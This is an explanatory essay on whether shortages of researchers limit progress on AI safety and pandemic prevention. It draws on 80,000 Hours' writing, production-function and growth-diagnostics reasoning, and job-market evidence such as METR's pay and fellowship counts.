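# Are researchers the bottleneck? How to judge whether talent shortages limit progress on AI risk and pandemic prevention

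## The claim that researchers are the bottleneck

A bottleneck, or binding constraint, is the input on which the same extra spending would now add most to progress on a problem. Since about 2015, some career advisers, funders and research groups have argued that talented researchers, not money, are the bottleneck for several of the world's most serious problems. The debate has mostly been about AI risk (the possibility that people lose control of advanced AI systems, or that a few people use them to seize power) and the prevention of pandemics, including engineered ones.

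The claim leads graduates to choose research over well-paid jobs whose salaries they could have donated, and it influences whether funders pay to train newcomers or pay for other things. Much of the argument has taken place within effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit from that movement, did a great deal to spread the claim and later to qualify it.

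### Bottlenecks, shortages and replaceability

A hypothetical bakery can sell every loaf it makes. Its two bakers can each shape 250 loaves a day, but its oven can bake only 400 a day. A third baker or a second oven would cost $30,000 a year. The marginal value of an input is how much one more unit of it adds to the result. Another baker would add nothing, because the oven is already at capacity, while another oven would add 100 loaves a day. The oven is therefore the bottleneck. With a second oven, the bakery can bake 800 loaves a day, so the bakers become the bottleneck and a third baker would add 250 loaves a day. Ovens and bakers are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more useful.

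A talent shortage differs from a bottleneck. Employers face a shortage when they want more people of a given kind than they can find at the pay and conditions they offer. If the bakery advertises for a pastry cook for months and nobody applies, it has a shortage, even if the oven is what limits how much bread it makes. It might also fill the third baker's post in a day from forty applications. Bakers were then the bottleneck until the new one was hired, but there was never a shortage of them.

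Replaceability is how much of what a person achieves in a post would have happened without them. If the new baker shapes 250 loaves and the runner-up would have shaped 200, the new baker is 80% replaceable. The runner-up does not vanish, of course, and may now be baking across the street. Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020), in *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, discuss a doctor who performs a hundred operations and seems to save a hundred lives, but whose presence in the profession really adds ten. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, names four things that move such a figure:

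- diminishing returns (Britain's 100,000 or so doctors already treat the sickest patients, so the next doctor treats milder cases);
- the effect of an extra candidate on pay, and through pay on how many people employers hire;
- differences in ability that pay does not reflect;
- whatever the displaced candidate goes on to do.

Todd thinks the calculation is usually too hard to be worth doing for a single career choice. For a whole field, it is easier to see what matters. If an organisation hires everyone it can find above a certain standard, a newcomer who meets that standard doesn't displace anyone.

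### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, the claim runs as follows.

1. Progress on these problems needs knowledge that nobody has yet.
2. Large funders arrived from about 2014, and money outran the people able to use it.
3. A few researchers produce much of the value.
4. Few people work on these problems.
5. So one more good researcher is worth more than one more donation the size of that researcher's salary.

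*Research skills*, 80,000 Hours' guide for people considering a research career, makes the plainest case that these problems need new knowledge. Preventing engineered pandemics takes people who can identify the biggest biological risks and develop better vaccines and treatments. Reducing AI risk takes people who can work out how to design machine-learning systems safely and how governments should respond. Very often, nobody knows which solutions to a neglected problem work, so research comes first. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that researchers are the bottleneck now. A problem can require new knowledge in the long run while progress this year depends on somebody paying for a factory or passing a law. 80,000 Hours also concedes that ideas have become harder to find. The world has nearly 25 times as many researchers as in 1930, and each new one probably adds less than earlier ones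 did.

The premise about money began partly as a forecast. In 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), Todd pointed out that Open Philanthropy, the foundation now named Coefficient Giving, might eventually give away as much as $8 billion. It was then granting several tens of millions of dollars a year, and would have to give well over $400 million a year to spend the fund down. Todd also expected donations from people "earning to give", or taking high-paying jobs in order to donate, to rise tenfold within a couple of years. Todd expected no comparable increase in the number of people who could do the work. AI safety already showed this pattern on a small scale. Elon Musk had given $10 million for research through the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, the amount it estimated the remaining high-quality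 proposals needed.

By 2020 Todd thought the gap between money and people, which he called an overhang, had narrowed. His rough guess was that the number of committed people had grown by 30% a year, or nearly threefold in four years, while the money had grown more slowly after its first jump. This premise was therefore fair in 2015 but weaker by 2020, and anyone who relies on it now needs to check whether it still holds.

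80,000 Hours cites several kinds of evidence for the idea that a few researchers produce much of the value. In one analysis of science journals, about 47% of papers had no citations, while the top 0.1% had more than 1,000 each. William Shockley, who shared the Nobel Prize for the transistor, counted publications and patents in laboratories and university departments and found a similar skew. He explained it by suggesting that research output is the product of separate abilities, such as choosing a question, finding a way into it and knowing when a result is worth having. If there are eight such abilities, someone 50% better than average at each will produce 1.5 to the eighth power, or about 26 times, the average output. Universities pay on fixed scales, so most of the extra value goes to the field and not to the researcher. 80,000 Hours also asked four biomedical professors how much money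 they would give up each year to gain one outstanding colleague. The lowest answer was about £100,000, and two were in the millions.

Citations partly track luck and fashion, as 80,000 Hours admits, and few people are 50% better than average at eight things at once. Even if the skew is real, it supports a narrower conclusion than people usually draw. It implies that exceptional researchers are valuable but ordinary ones add rather little, so a field could need ten particular people and have no use for a thousand others.

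80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and tens on each of many other risks. (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend; control means keeping them from doing harm even if they pursue other aims.) Diminishing returns imply that the 1,001st person should matter far more than Britain's 100,001st doctor. In very small organisations, returns can even rise for a while, since extra staff allow people to specialise. But a small field also has few managers and few posts, so a newcomer may find nowhere to be useful.

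### Why money does not simply buy researchers

The four premises are not enough to show that researchers are the bottleneck. Under Todd's 2015 definition, a cause is constrained by a type of talent when adding a paid worker with that talent would bring much more progress than adding funding equal to the worker's salary. If that funding could promptly hire a good researcher, the researcher and the money would be worth the same, however brilliant or scarce researchers are. A cause can therefore meet the definition only if using money to get good researchers is slow or costs much more than their salaries.

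Todd's account of why some fields lack certain kinds of people in effect defends this missing premise. Todd argues that someone who cares whether AI systems turn out safe will pick better research questions than someone who finds the topic merely interesting, and a salary cannot make a person care. Funders also cannot easily check the work. In the 2015 article, Todd imagines paying ordinary computer scientists to study the risks of AI. The questions are ill-defined, good progress is hard to recognise from one day to the next, and the researchers may struggle to guess which lines of work the funder would value. Training also takes years, so a sudden rise in funding leaves a temporary mismatch between funding and trained researchers, which matters more the sooner the problem has to be solved.

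Higher pay helps less than one might expect. The people who most want to do good tend to care least about money, and universities have fixed pay scales. An employer who offers more to attract one person also usually has to raise everyone else's pay to be fair. If ten staff earn $100,000 each and it takes a 10% higher salary to attract an eleventh, that hire costs $110,000 in salary plus $100,000 in raises for the other ten, or $210,000 in all.

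Todd also argues that a motivated person can often find existing funding from a university, a government department or another foundation, but having an extra $100,000 doesn't make it similarly easy to find a motivated person.

The best objection comes from a commenter on the blogger agent18's essay *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, who argues that a shortage exists only at a given price, as with onions at ten rupees a kilo. Plenty of postdoctoral researchers work on other subjects for modest pay, and the commenter suggests that some would switch for double the salary and learn a neighbouring field in a few years. If organisations cannot afford to double the salary, the commenter suggests, their problem may be money. Todd had already granted part of this in 2015, writing that "there's always some conversion rate between money and talent". The claim that researchers are the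 bottleneck therefore depends on an empirical question that is still in dispute, which is how many more able people a given rise in pay brings in, and how soon.

### From "talent gaps" to particular skills

In the 2015 article, Todd advised a movement that he believed thought too much about donations. He argued that fewer people should earn to give and more should acquire expertise and work on the problems directly. He made exceptions for charities campaigning against factory farming, which had plenty of keen volunteers but no funds to hire them, and for programmes that give cash to the world's poorest people, which could use almost any sum.

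Many readers took "talent" to mean talented people in general. 80,000 Hours accepted part of the blame in a correction published in November 2018, *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*. It argued that fields lack specific skills and hardly ever lack "talent". For AI, the people it listed as needed at the time were machine-learning researchers who could define the field, people who could run small non-profits, policy researchers who could turn muddled questions into ones that others can work on, and experts placed to take influential government jobs. All of them also had to understand the long-term risks of AI. Narrower profiles are harder to fill, so a "talent gap" may be a sign that most people cannot easily contribute.

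In place of the contrast between talent and funding, the correction offered eight kinds of bottleneck:

- **funding**: money from donations or fundraising;
- **insights**: new ideas about how to solve the problem;
- **awareness and support**: the number of people who take the issue seriously, and the influence they have;
- **political capital**: the political power available for it;
- **coordination**: how well existing resources work together;
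- **community building**: finding others who want to work on it;
- **logistics and operations**: the capacity to deliver programmes at scale;
- **leadership and management**: the capacity to form concrete plans and carry them out.

Researchers are not on the list. The nearest entry is insights, which more researchers may or may not supply. According to the correction, an organisation can also lack both money and a certain skill, or neither, and a bottleneck can shift within a couple of years, well before someone who starts training for it has finished.

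It did not end the confusion, partly because several definitions stayed in use. Todd's 2015 definition compares marginal values. The correction mentions another, under which an organisation is talent constrained if someone able to take a job there would typically contribute more by taking it than by earning to give. The EA Forum's *Talent vs. funding constraints* gives an example closer to a plain shortage, in which one organisation has $5 million a year and has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable, while another has under $1 million and cannot afford to hire the good people who write to it.

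In Open Philanthropy's 2018 recruitment round, more than a hundred applicants had strong résumés and seemed to share the foundation's mission, and it hired five. agent18, who had been about to retrain in statistics because of advice about talent gaps, concluded that there was no shortage of researchers. In a 2020 interview with Koehler and colleagues, Todd argued instead that a foundation with billions of dollars would have hired more of the people it tried out if more of them could have done the job without long training, or if it had had the managers to train them. The hiring numbers are consistent with both explanations. Todd also said that effective altruism had first needed money, then able people of almost any kind, and by 2020 needed specialists, managers and organisations able to put newcomers to work.

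### The positions in 2026

Today's disagreement is mostly about AI risk. *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界 that relays a Business Insider report, says that Beth Barnes sees a shortage of researchers. Barnes founded METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and has posts open at up to $503,000 a year. MATS Research, which trains newcomers to the field, concluded from 23 interviews that the shortage is of senior researchers who can supervise juniors. Others say the field is short of generalists who can run programmes, operations or whole organisations. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) lists executives and research managers among the posts that are hard to fill. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, posting as lukeprog (2026), argues in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that the shortage is of people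 who can find, judge and set up projects for funders to pay for. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that money is still the constraint for some good organisations, and named five, including METR, that could use another $10 million.

### What can be tested

Some of the premises can be checked by counting. Anyone can compare the growth in grants with the growth in the number of people working on the problem, provided they say who counts as working on it. The skew in research output can also be measured, at least in publications and citations, though a much-cited paper may not have made anyone safer. It is harder to test whether a problem needs new knowledge. The most useful check is to look for measures that experts already agree on but nobody has carried out. A long list of these would suggest that the obstacle is something other than a shortage of researchers.

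Nobody can directly observe what one more researcher would add, so the claim needs indirect tests. If employers face a real shortage, pay should rise, posts should stay open and few applicants should meet the standard. If an extra researcher is worth more than the salary, organisations should be willing to give up large donations to get one. Past sudden increases in the number of researchers should have sped up progress, provided that progress itself didn't cause them. Finally, adding researchers should help more than adding other inputs, such as money or political capital, because a field can have rising pay and unfilled posts while something else limits its output.

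## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

The claim that "AI safety is talent constrained" is too vague to test against evidence such as pay or vacancies. The blogger agent18 prefaced another essay, *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, with a reader's advice to split the claim into narrower ones that evidence could refute. In the reader's invented example, salaries rise by 20% in a year while the number of open questions that researchers solve falls by 40%. People might disagree about whether solved questions are a good measure, but they could check the numbers.

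Even a narrow claim may not show how much another researcher would add. For example, the fact that an employer rejects 97% of applicants doesn't show whether one more researcher would add a little or a lot. The claim has to be about marginal value, so it has to specify the result wanted, the kind of person, the period, and what the extra person is compared with.

### What to settle first

Progress on AI risk could mean more papers, more methods that work, more companies using those methods, or a lower chance of catastrophe. Each may have a different bottleneck. Suppose researchers have already devised forty ways to catch an AI model deceiving its users, and companies use two of them. Another researcher would add methods but do little to make the models people use safer. Nobody can observe the chance of catastrophe directly, so a sensible measure of progress is the result closest to it that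 can be observed within the period.

The kind of person matters because an organisation can be short of one kind and have plenty of another. In 2019 Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to found charities, filled 17 of about 20 places. It told agent18 it would have taken more people if there had been better candidates. But Peter Hurford of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, said it had turned away strong applicants because it lacked money and managers. So the claim that effective altruism is short of talent was roughly true of founders but false of the researchers Hurford wanted.

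The period also matters. A year later, Charity Entrepreneurship had more than ten times as many applications for the same number of places, and expected to find more good founders than it had grants for. Organisations usually describe their needs over the next year or so, but 80,000 Hours suggests that someone investing in new skills should look 5 to 20 years ahead. The number of experienced researchers in a field is nearly fixed over one year, and employers mostly compete for the same people. Over ten years, newcomers can become experienced, so the limit may be the number of places where they can learn.

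People making this claim most often leave out the comparison. Almost any competent researcher adds something, so "we need more researchers" is trivially true if the alternative is nothing. The useful comparison is with spending the same money on something else, such as computing power, a manager or a campaign for a new law. The cost of a researcher should include recruitment, training and supervisors' time. 80,000 Hours points out that an organisation can value its recent hires very highly and still be right not to look for more, because a hiring round brings costs, delays and risks that keeping existing staff does not.

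A funder and a graduate also need different comparisons. The funder has to pay to find a good researcher. A graduate who would be a good researcher doesn't need to be found, so they can compare their own research with the donations they could make from a better-paid job. One more researcher could be worth far more than a salary, which matters to the graduate, yet cost so much to find that the funder should spend the money on something else.

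With these choices made, "AI safety is talent constrained" might become:

> From 2027 to 2029, spending $15 million to add ten people who can lead their own projects on detecting deception by AI models would put more working detection methods into use at the leading AI companies than spending the same amount on computing power, research managers or policy work.

The sum allows $500,000 per person per year for pay, recruitment and overheads. The evidence will still be indirect, but it is now clear which evidence counts. A vacancy for a junior engineer or a large pool of applicants for a policy fellowship has little bearing on the claim. The claim could also be false even if all ten researchers did excellent work.

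### How inputs combine

Whether another researcher helps depends on what other resources the field has. Economists describe this relationship with a production function, which gives the output for any combination of inputs.

An invented field has 600 junior researchers and 100 supervisors, each able to direct four juniors, so only 400 juniors have useful work. Adding 10% more juniors would not change that number. Adding 10% more supervisors would raise it to 440, and output would rise by 10%. The shadow price of an input is what one more unit would be worth, whether or not anyone pays that price. Here the shadow price of a supervisor is the work of four juniors, and that of a junior is zero. This holds until the field has 150 supervisors, when every junior has a supervisor and another would add nothing.

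In practice, supervisors can stretch a little, and juniors can learn from each other. A softer rule allows for this:

Y = 2 / (1/L + 1/S)

L is the number of juniors, and S is the amount of supervision, measured in units of what one junior ideally receives. Y is output, scaled so that 100 juniors with 100 units of supervision produce 100. With 150 juniors and 100 units of supervision, output is 120. Under the strict rule it would be 100, since 50 juniors would have nothing useful to do. Raising L by 10%, to 165, increases output to 124.5, a gain of 3.8%. Raising S by 10% instead, to 110, increases output to 126.9, a larger gain of 5.8%.

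The two rules differ in their elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the inputs divided by the percentage change in the ratio of their marginal values. At the starting point of the softer example, one more unit of supervision would add 0.72 to output and one more junior would add 0.32. Supervision is 2.25 times as valuable at the margin, which is the square of the ratio of juniors to supervision (1.5). If that ratio rises by 1%, the relative value of supervision rises by about 2%, so the elasticity is one half. In the strict example, the elasticity is zero because no number of juniors can make up for a missing supervisor. If AI systems could do exactly what juniors do, the elasticity between the two would be infinite.

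If the elasticity is below one, adding more of a single input can raise output only up to a limit. With supervision fixed at 100 units, output in the softer example stays below 200 even with a million juniors. There is no such limit when the elasticity is above one, and a field can then make up for almost any shortage with enough of another input.

Identifying the bottleneck requires dividing each of these gains by its cost. If a junior costs $100,000 a year, the 15 extra juniors cost $1.5 million and add 4.5 units of output, or 3.0 per million dollars. If a unit of supervision also costs $100,000, the 10 extra units cost $1 million and add 6.9 units of output, so supervision is the bottleneck. But supervision may cost more, because experienced researchers are expensive and supervising leaves them less time for their own research. Above about $230,000 per unit of supervision, juniors become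 the bottleneck. At $300,000, for example, supervision adds only 2.3 units of output per million dollars. Under the strict rule, extra juniors are not worth paying for at any price.

Real elasticities are hard to estimate. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity between researchers and computing power at AI companies, and got opposite results depending on how it measured computing power. When it used the plain quantity, the elasticity was 2.58, which makes the two easy substitutes. When it instead counted how many experiments the companies could run at close to the scale of the most advanced models, the two were strong complements. The analysis also treated all research labour as alike, and could not fully separate the effect of staff on computing power from the effect of computing power on staff. It studied research that makes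 AI more capable, and safety research may combine its inputs differently. For now, elasticity is more useful for spotting hidden assumptions than for providing a reliable number.

### Four tests from development economics

Economists who advise poor countries face a similar problem. A country may have bad roads, few schools, corrupt courts and expensive credit, and its government can't fix everything. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) proposed looking for the constraint whose removal would increase growth most. They criticized the habit of giving governments a long list of reforms and hoping each would help.

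Easing one constraint has a direct effect, but it also changes how much harm other problems do, sometimes for the worse. For example, if a country protects its car makers with a tariff and then makes imported parts cheaper, it may draw even more resources into an industry that was already too large. Such side effects are nearly impossible to predict, so Hausmann and colleagues recommended reforms with a large direct effect, which side effects are less likely to cancel.

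The most binding constraint need not be the most obvious problem. Rodrik (2013), in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, gives the example of a huge tax on the aircraft industry in a poor country. It may be the country's worst tax, yet abolishing it would hardly affect growth. Likewise, a post that has been empty for two years may be the hardest in its field to fill without being what limits the field's progress.

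A later manual by Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008), *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, turned the idea into a way of weighing evidence. Lippolis (2022), in *Diagnostics for Industrialisation*, a review of such methods, lists its four signs that a constraint is binding. Each has a counterpart for researchers:

1. The constraint has a high shadow price. Would organisations give up more for one extra researcher of the kind in question than for other inputs of the same cost?
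2. Changes in the constraint produce large changes in the result. When the number of such researchers rose, did progress speed up?
3. People try to get round the constraint. Do organisations accept expense or inconvenience to manage without these researchers, or to produce their own?
4. Those who need the scarce input least do best. Are the projects that need few such researchers thriving while those that need many stall?

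Brazil and El Salvador show why price matters more than a head count. Workers in both countries had little schooling by Latin American standards, but educated workers in Brazil earned close to the highest returns on their schooling in the region, while returns in El Salvador were below the regional average. Hausmann and colleagues concluded that a lack of education might be holding Brazil back but was not a main cause of El Salvador's slow growth. By the same reasoning, a count of only about 1,000 people working on AI alignment and control doesn't show that they are the bottleneck unless there is also some sign that adding another person would be worth a lot.

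That sign is harder to find in a charitable field than in a national economy. Fixed pay scales at universities may hide a high shadow price, and a high salary may only reflect what a few funders believe. A foundation may not find out for years that it has overvalued a line of research, whereas a company eventually loses money if it overvalues its engineers.

El Salvador is also an example of a constraint easing with little effect. Its emigrants began sending home much more money, which should have raised investment if a lack of savings had been the obstacle. But domestic saving fell by almost as much as the transfers rose, and investment hardly changed.

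Extra schooling has often been just as disappointing. Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, compare Thailand and Ghana, which both greatly expanded schooling after 1970. Thai incomes soared while Ghanaian incomes stagnated. Schooling may not fully explain Thailand's boom either, because a wave of Japanese investment arrived in the same period. They suggest three possible reasons why more schooling can fail to bring growth: other obstacles may keep firms from using people's skills, schools may not be teaching the skills, or a badly working labour market may keep skilled people from getting hired. The second is a serious concern because, in six of the ten developing countries for which they cite data, at least half of the young adults who had finished primary school could not read a few sentences without help.

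A training programme for AI safety researchers could fail to speed up progress for several reasons. If its graduates are good but lack supervisors or computing power, researchers are not the bottleneck. If they are good but employers fail to recognise them, the problem is hiring. If the programme taught them too little, a shortage of capable researchers may still be the bottleneck, even with hundreds of new people in the field.

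Attempts to get round a shortage are more useful evidence than complaints because they take money or effort. Companies short of skills bring in foreign workers or train their own staff. A research group might retrain physicists, open an office abroad or drop questions that need too many experts. It might also give work to AI systems, but it could do that because AI is cheap, even when plenty of people are available. The evidence is strongest when the workaround is clearly worse or more expensive than ordinary hiring would be if there were enough candidates.

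The remaining test compares activities that need a lot of the resource thought to be scarce with activities that need little of it. Development economists use the example of a desert where camels do well and hippos are absent, which suggests that water is scarce. In AI safety, one might compare large automated experiments, which two senior researchers can run, with theoretical work, in which every junior researcher needs a senior colleague. If theory stalls even though funders offer it money, senior researchers are probably scarce. But the same pattern would appear without any shortage if funders preferred experiments.

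No single sign is conclusive, so the manual uses each one to update a probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that senior researchers are the bottleneck in a field, and that posts stay open for months in 80% of fields where this is so and 40% of fields where it isn't. If posts in this field stay open for months, the estimate should rise to 46%, because (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.46. A second sign of the same strength would raise it to 63%, but only if it were independent of the first. High pay and long vacancies usually aren't independent, because both can result from one funder's sudden enthusiasm.

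Lippolis reports that the economist Avinash Dixit argued this approach needs background research on how often each symptom accompanies each problem. Economists can draw on decades of data from many countries, but there are far fewer comparable cases among research fields, and the percentages above are invented. Each symptom should therefore shift someone's opinion about what limits AI safety only modestly.

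### When several inputs bind at once

An Inter-American Development Bank blog post argues that growth diagnostics seldom produces priorities in practice. Almost any developing country has poor infrastructure, too few skills, costly finance and weak government, and an analyst can make each look like a major constraint. The economist Francisco Rodríguez asked why a government should remove one constraint completely when it could halve two. Lippolis notes that the method's inventors often recommend working on several constraints at once.

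The numerical examples support this. In the softer one, if juniors and units of supervision cost the same, it is best to buy only supervision up to 150 units, then equal amounts of both. In the strict one, testing one input at a time would lead someone to conclude wrongly that neither matters. With 150 supervisors and 600 juniors, one more supervisor or one more junior alone adds nothing, but a supervisor and four juniors together add the work of four people.

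Philippe Aghion and Steven Durlauf raised the related problem that growth diagnostics cannot deal with cases where both the supply of an input and the demand for it are lacking. This can easily happen in small research fields. Few people train for the work because there are hardly any posts, and employers create few posts because hardly anyone could fill them. The usual signs of a shortage, high pay and long vacancies, are then missing. Yet creating new posts and training places together might speed up progress a great deal, so it is worth testing likely pairs of inputs as well as single ones.

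Rodrik replies that a country with many problems still has to decide which to tackle first. He accepts that nobody can be certain of having found the binding constraint, but thinks the method at least makes people who recommend a policy say what they believe the constraint is and what evidence they have. A wrong diagnosis can also do harm. If a country invests little because it lacks savings, reforms that make investment more attractive will push up interest rates. If AI safety lacks experienced researchers, money for new posts may mostly raise their pay and move them between employers. If the field lacks posts, new training programmes will leave more graduates without work.

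Rodrik's reply is a convincing defence of setting priorities, but it doesn't justify expecting a single bottleneck. It is more realistic to rank inputs by what each would add per dollar, with some allowance for the effect of adding two together. The ranking will also go out of date. The Dominican Republic had more than a decade of very fast growth after fairly modest reforms, until a banking crisis in 2002. Hausmann and colleagues took this as a sign that growth had made other constraints, such as weak institutions, more damaging.

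### Whether a field has one production function

All of this assumes that a field turns inputs into results according to some stable rule. That may not hold for AI safety, which includes people who study the inner workings of AI models, people who test models for dangerous abilities and people who draft laws. One group may be waiting for computing power, another for senior staff and a third for an election, so an average over all three might not describe any of them. There is also no obvious way to add up their results, because nobody knows how many good tests are worth as much as one good law.

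Economists sometimes deal with this by breaking research into tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for instance, models AI research as a range of complementary tasks, with an elasticity of substitution between zero and one. This is more realistic than treating research as a single lump of labour, but the model by design excludes the possibility that a lack of computing power for training or experiments holds back progress, so it can't be used to test whether computing power is the bottleneck.

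The choice of result can also hide an assumption. The economists Jesus Felipe and Norio Usui criticised growth diagnostics for assuming that more investment is the way to faster growth, when in the short run countries may gain more by using existing investment better. Anyone who asks what limits AI safety research likewise assumes that more research is the way to make AI safer.

If researchers' abilities are so uneven that a few produce most of the value, the average contribution of the last hundred recruits may be a poor guide to what the next one will add.

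These are good reasons to distrust claims about a whole field, but they apply less to claims about a single line of work. People who work on detecting deception by AI models use broadly similar methods and need broadly similar staff, so it makes sense to ask what another project leader would add there. Someone who says that AI safety as a whole is short of researchers should be able to name the lines of work where this is true and explain why those matter most.

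## Reading the job market: pay, vacancies and applicants

Salaries, vacancies and application counts are the easiest evidence to find on whether AI safety lacks researchers. They can reveal a shortage, but a shortage alone doesn't mean that researchers are the bottleneck. Economists worked out much of how to interpret this evidence in the 1950s, when many Americans feared that their country was running out of scientists and engineers.

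### How economists recognise a shortage

Blank and Stigler (1957) insisted in *Demand and Supply* that demand and supply are schedules, each covering a range of quantities. Employers might want 50,000 engineers at one salary but only 40,000 at a higher one, so there is no single number that a country needs. If employers want more engineers than they can hire at current pay, they compete for them and pay rises. Blank and Stigler therefore checked whether engineers' pay had risen relative to pay in other jobs.

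The Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government* reports that engineers' salaries had fallen since 1939 relative to the earnings of doctors, dentists and lawyers and to the wages of manufacturing workers. Supply had kept up well, with the number of American chemists and engineers growing more than 17 times as much as the labour force over about eighty years.

This test can miss a real shortage if employers are slow to raise pay. Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, describe how this can happen. Employers with empty posts raise their pay a little, which attracts some people, but by then demand has grown again, so pay is still too low to fill the posts.

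A companion paper, Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, gives the mathematics. With only one kind of worker, it comes down to two equations:

dp/dt = kX

dX/dt = e − mkX

Here p is pay, X is the number of unfilled posts, and k is how fast employers raise pay for each unfilled post. At unchanged pay, demand grows by e posts a year. Each extra dollar of pay narrows the gap between demand and supply by m posts, because some workers join and employers drop some posts. If the market starts in balance, X grows towards e/(mk) and stays near it while demand keeps growing at the same rate.

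Suppose employers in a hypothetical field want 40 more researchers each year at unchanged pay. Every extra $10,000 of pay cuts vacancies by 20, and employers raise pay by $200 a year for each vacancy. Vacancies then climb towards 100, where pay rises by $20,000 a year, just enough to offset the growth in demand, but stays $50,000 below the level that would fill every post. If employers raised pay by $400 a year for each vacancy, vacancies would level off at 50, with pay still rising by $20,000 a year. If demand stopped growing, half the vacancies would disappear in less than two years.

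A shortage of this kind can last for years, but pay should be rising throughout. If posts stay empty while pay is flat, the cause is more likely to be a fixed pay scale or an employer in no hurry to hire.

Arrow also considered many markets at once, since engineers can do some of the work of mathematicians, and employers can replace some mathematicians with computing. When demand rises steadily in one market, pay eventually rises in all the markets linked to it, including those where demand hasn't grown. Pay for AI safety researchers could therefore rise simply because AI companies want the same people for other work.

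Shortages and surpluses can also exist side by side. Xue and Larson (2015), in *STEM crisis or STEM surplus?*, concluded that the United States had both in science and engineering. It had too few nuclear and electrical engineers with PhDs and US citizenship, and too many biology PhDs hoping to become professors. They compared the job market to a taxi rank, where either taxis or passengers may be waiting. Different ranks in the same city can have different queues, which a citywide average would hide. *Is There Really a STEM Workforce Shortage?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly criticizes American debates for often ignoring differences between fields, levels of education, occupations and places.

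### Why employers don't simply pay more

The commenter who compared researchers to onions rightly argued that a shortage exists only at a given price, so anyone who reports a shortage of researchers should say at what salary. The commenter also argued that an employer who can't afford to pay more is short of money rather than researchers. This assumes that an employer can fill a post by paying one person the going rate, which is often false.

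One reason is that existing staff get the rise too. In the example of ten people earning $100,000 each, using a 10% rise to attract an eleventh costs $210,000, made up of $110,000 for the new recruit and $10,000 more for each of the other ten. Economists use the term monopsony for this situation, where an employer has to raise pay to attract more workers.

Such an employer can have a vacancy that it would lose money by filling. If another researcher is worth $180,000 a year to it, it would gladly hire one at $100,000, so it advertises. But to attract one it would have to raise everyone's pay, which would leave it $30,000 a year worse off, so it keeps pay where it is and the post stays open.

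The cost of each additional researcher depends on how many people respond to the higher pay. If the same 10% rise attracted five good researchers instead of one, the extra cost would be $650,000, or $130,000 each. An employer that has to spend $210,000 to get one $110,000 researcher is short of both money and researchers. A funder therefore needs to know how many good researchers a given sum would bring in, rather than which of the two shortages is the real one.

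Employers can avoid some of this cost by giving a new hire a signing bonus or a more senior title. That may cause resentment, and it doesn't help if the right people don't exist yet. Higher pay also attracts more applicants of every kind, which is little help if the employer can't tell who is good.

### How many people, and how many posts

A 2025 count put the number of full-time AI safety workers at about 1,100, though some insiders think this is too low. Counts that go organisation by organisation can easily miss academics, independent researchers and company staff whose job titles don't mention safety. There is also no agreed line between making an AI system safer and making it work properly, so drawing it elsewhere could give a much larger number.

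Research fellowships, which typically give people a few months of supervised work, are on course to graduate 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. MATS reports that 80% of its fellows from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. If the same share of all 2026 fellows did so, 1,600 to 2,000 people would join the field, more than everyone in the 2025 count.

That is unlikely. MATS is prestigious, and fellows from short or remote programmes may be less likely to stay. The total also double-counts people who attend more than one fellowship. Still, a field of this size probably could not create well over a thousand new posts in a year. On these numbers, the field has no general shortage of beginners and may soon have too many. Butz, Bloom and colleagues (2003), in *Is There a Shortage of Scientists and Engineers?*, warned that training more scientists destabilises the job market unless the number of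 jobs also grows for at least the next ten years.

Many of the fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Such low rates are weak evidence of a surplus, because they are a poor guide to how many able people fail to get in anywhere. For example, 3,000 people might all apply to the same ten programmes, each with 100 places. Each programme would then accept 3.3% of its applicants, but a third of the people would get a place somewhere, as long as nobody took two.

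Acceptance rates also depend heavily on publicity. The tenfold rise in applications to Charity Entrepreneurship was expected to cut its acceptance rate from 11.7% in 2019 to under 1% in 2020, according to *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*.

It is more useful to know how many people reach the last stage than how many apply. In 2019 Charity Entrepreneurship had 27 finalists but left some of its places empty, so it was short of people it wanted. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave trials to 17 people for five research posts, and thought several of those it turned down would do very well there in future. Both organisations turned away most of their applicants, but they had different problems.

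### What METR's vacancies reveal

The best-known vacancies in AI safety are at METR, which has 35 staff and whose founder, Beth Barnes, wants it to be many times larger. According to 金融界, relaying Business Insider in August 2026, Barnes said that METR had raised the money it needed but was limited by the supply of people. Neev Parikh, a researcher there, said that a shortage of staff limited the questions METR could study, especially about how AI models reason internally. Parikh also wished the whole field had ten times as many people.

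Employers have an incentive to report shortages, because doing so also advertises their jobs for free. But METR has also spent money trying to fill its posts. By May 2024 it was offering research scientists $158,000 to $365,000 a year and research engineers $180,000 to $420,000. In December 2025, its *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* advert offered $250,000 to $450,000, plus a $21,000 bonus for referring someone to the post. By August 2026, its *Member of Technical Staff* advert, which merged all its researcher posts into one, offered $286,000 to $503,000.

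The bottom of the range rose by 14% in less than a year, and the top by 12%. In another advert, in March 2026, METR said that very experienced and exceptional researchers might get much more than the stated range. This roughly fits the kind of shortage Arrow and Capron described, with open posts and pay rising year after year.

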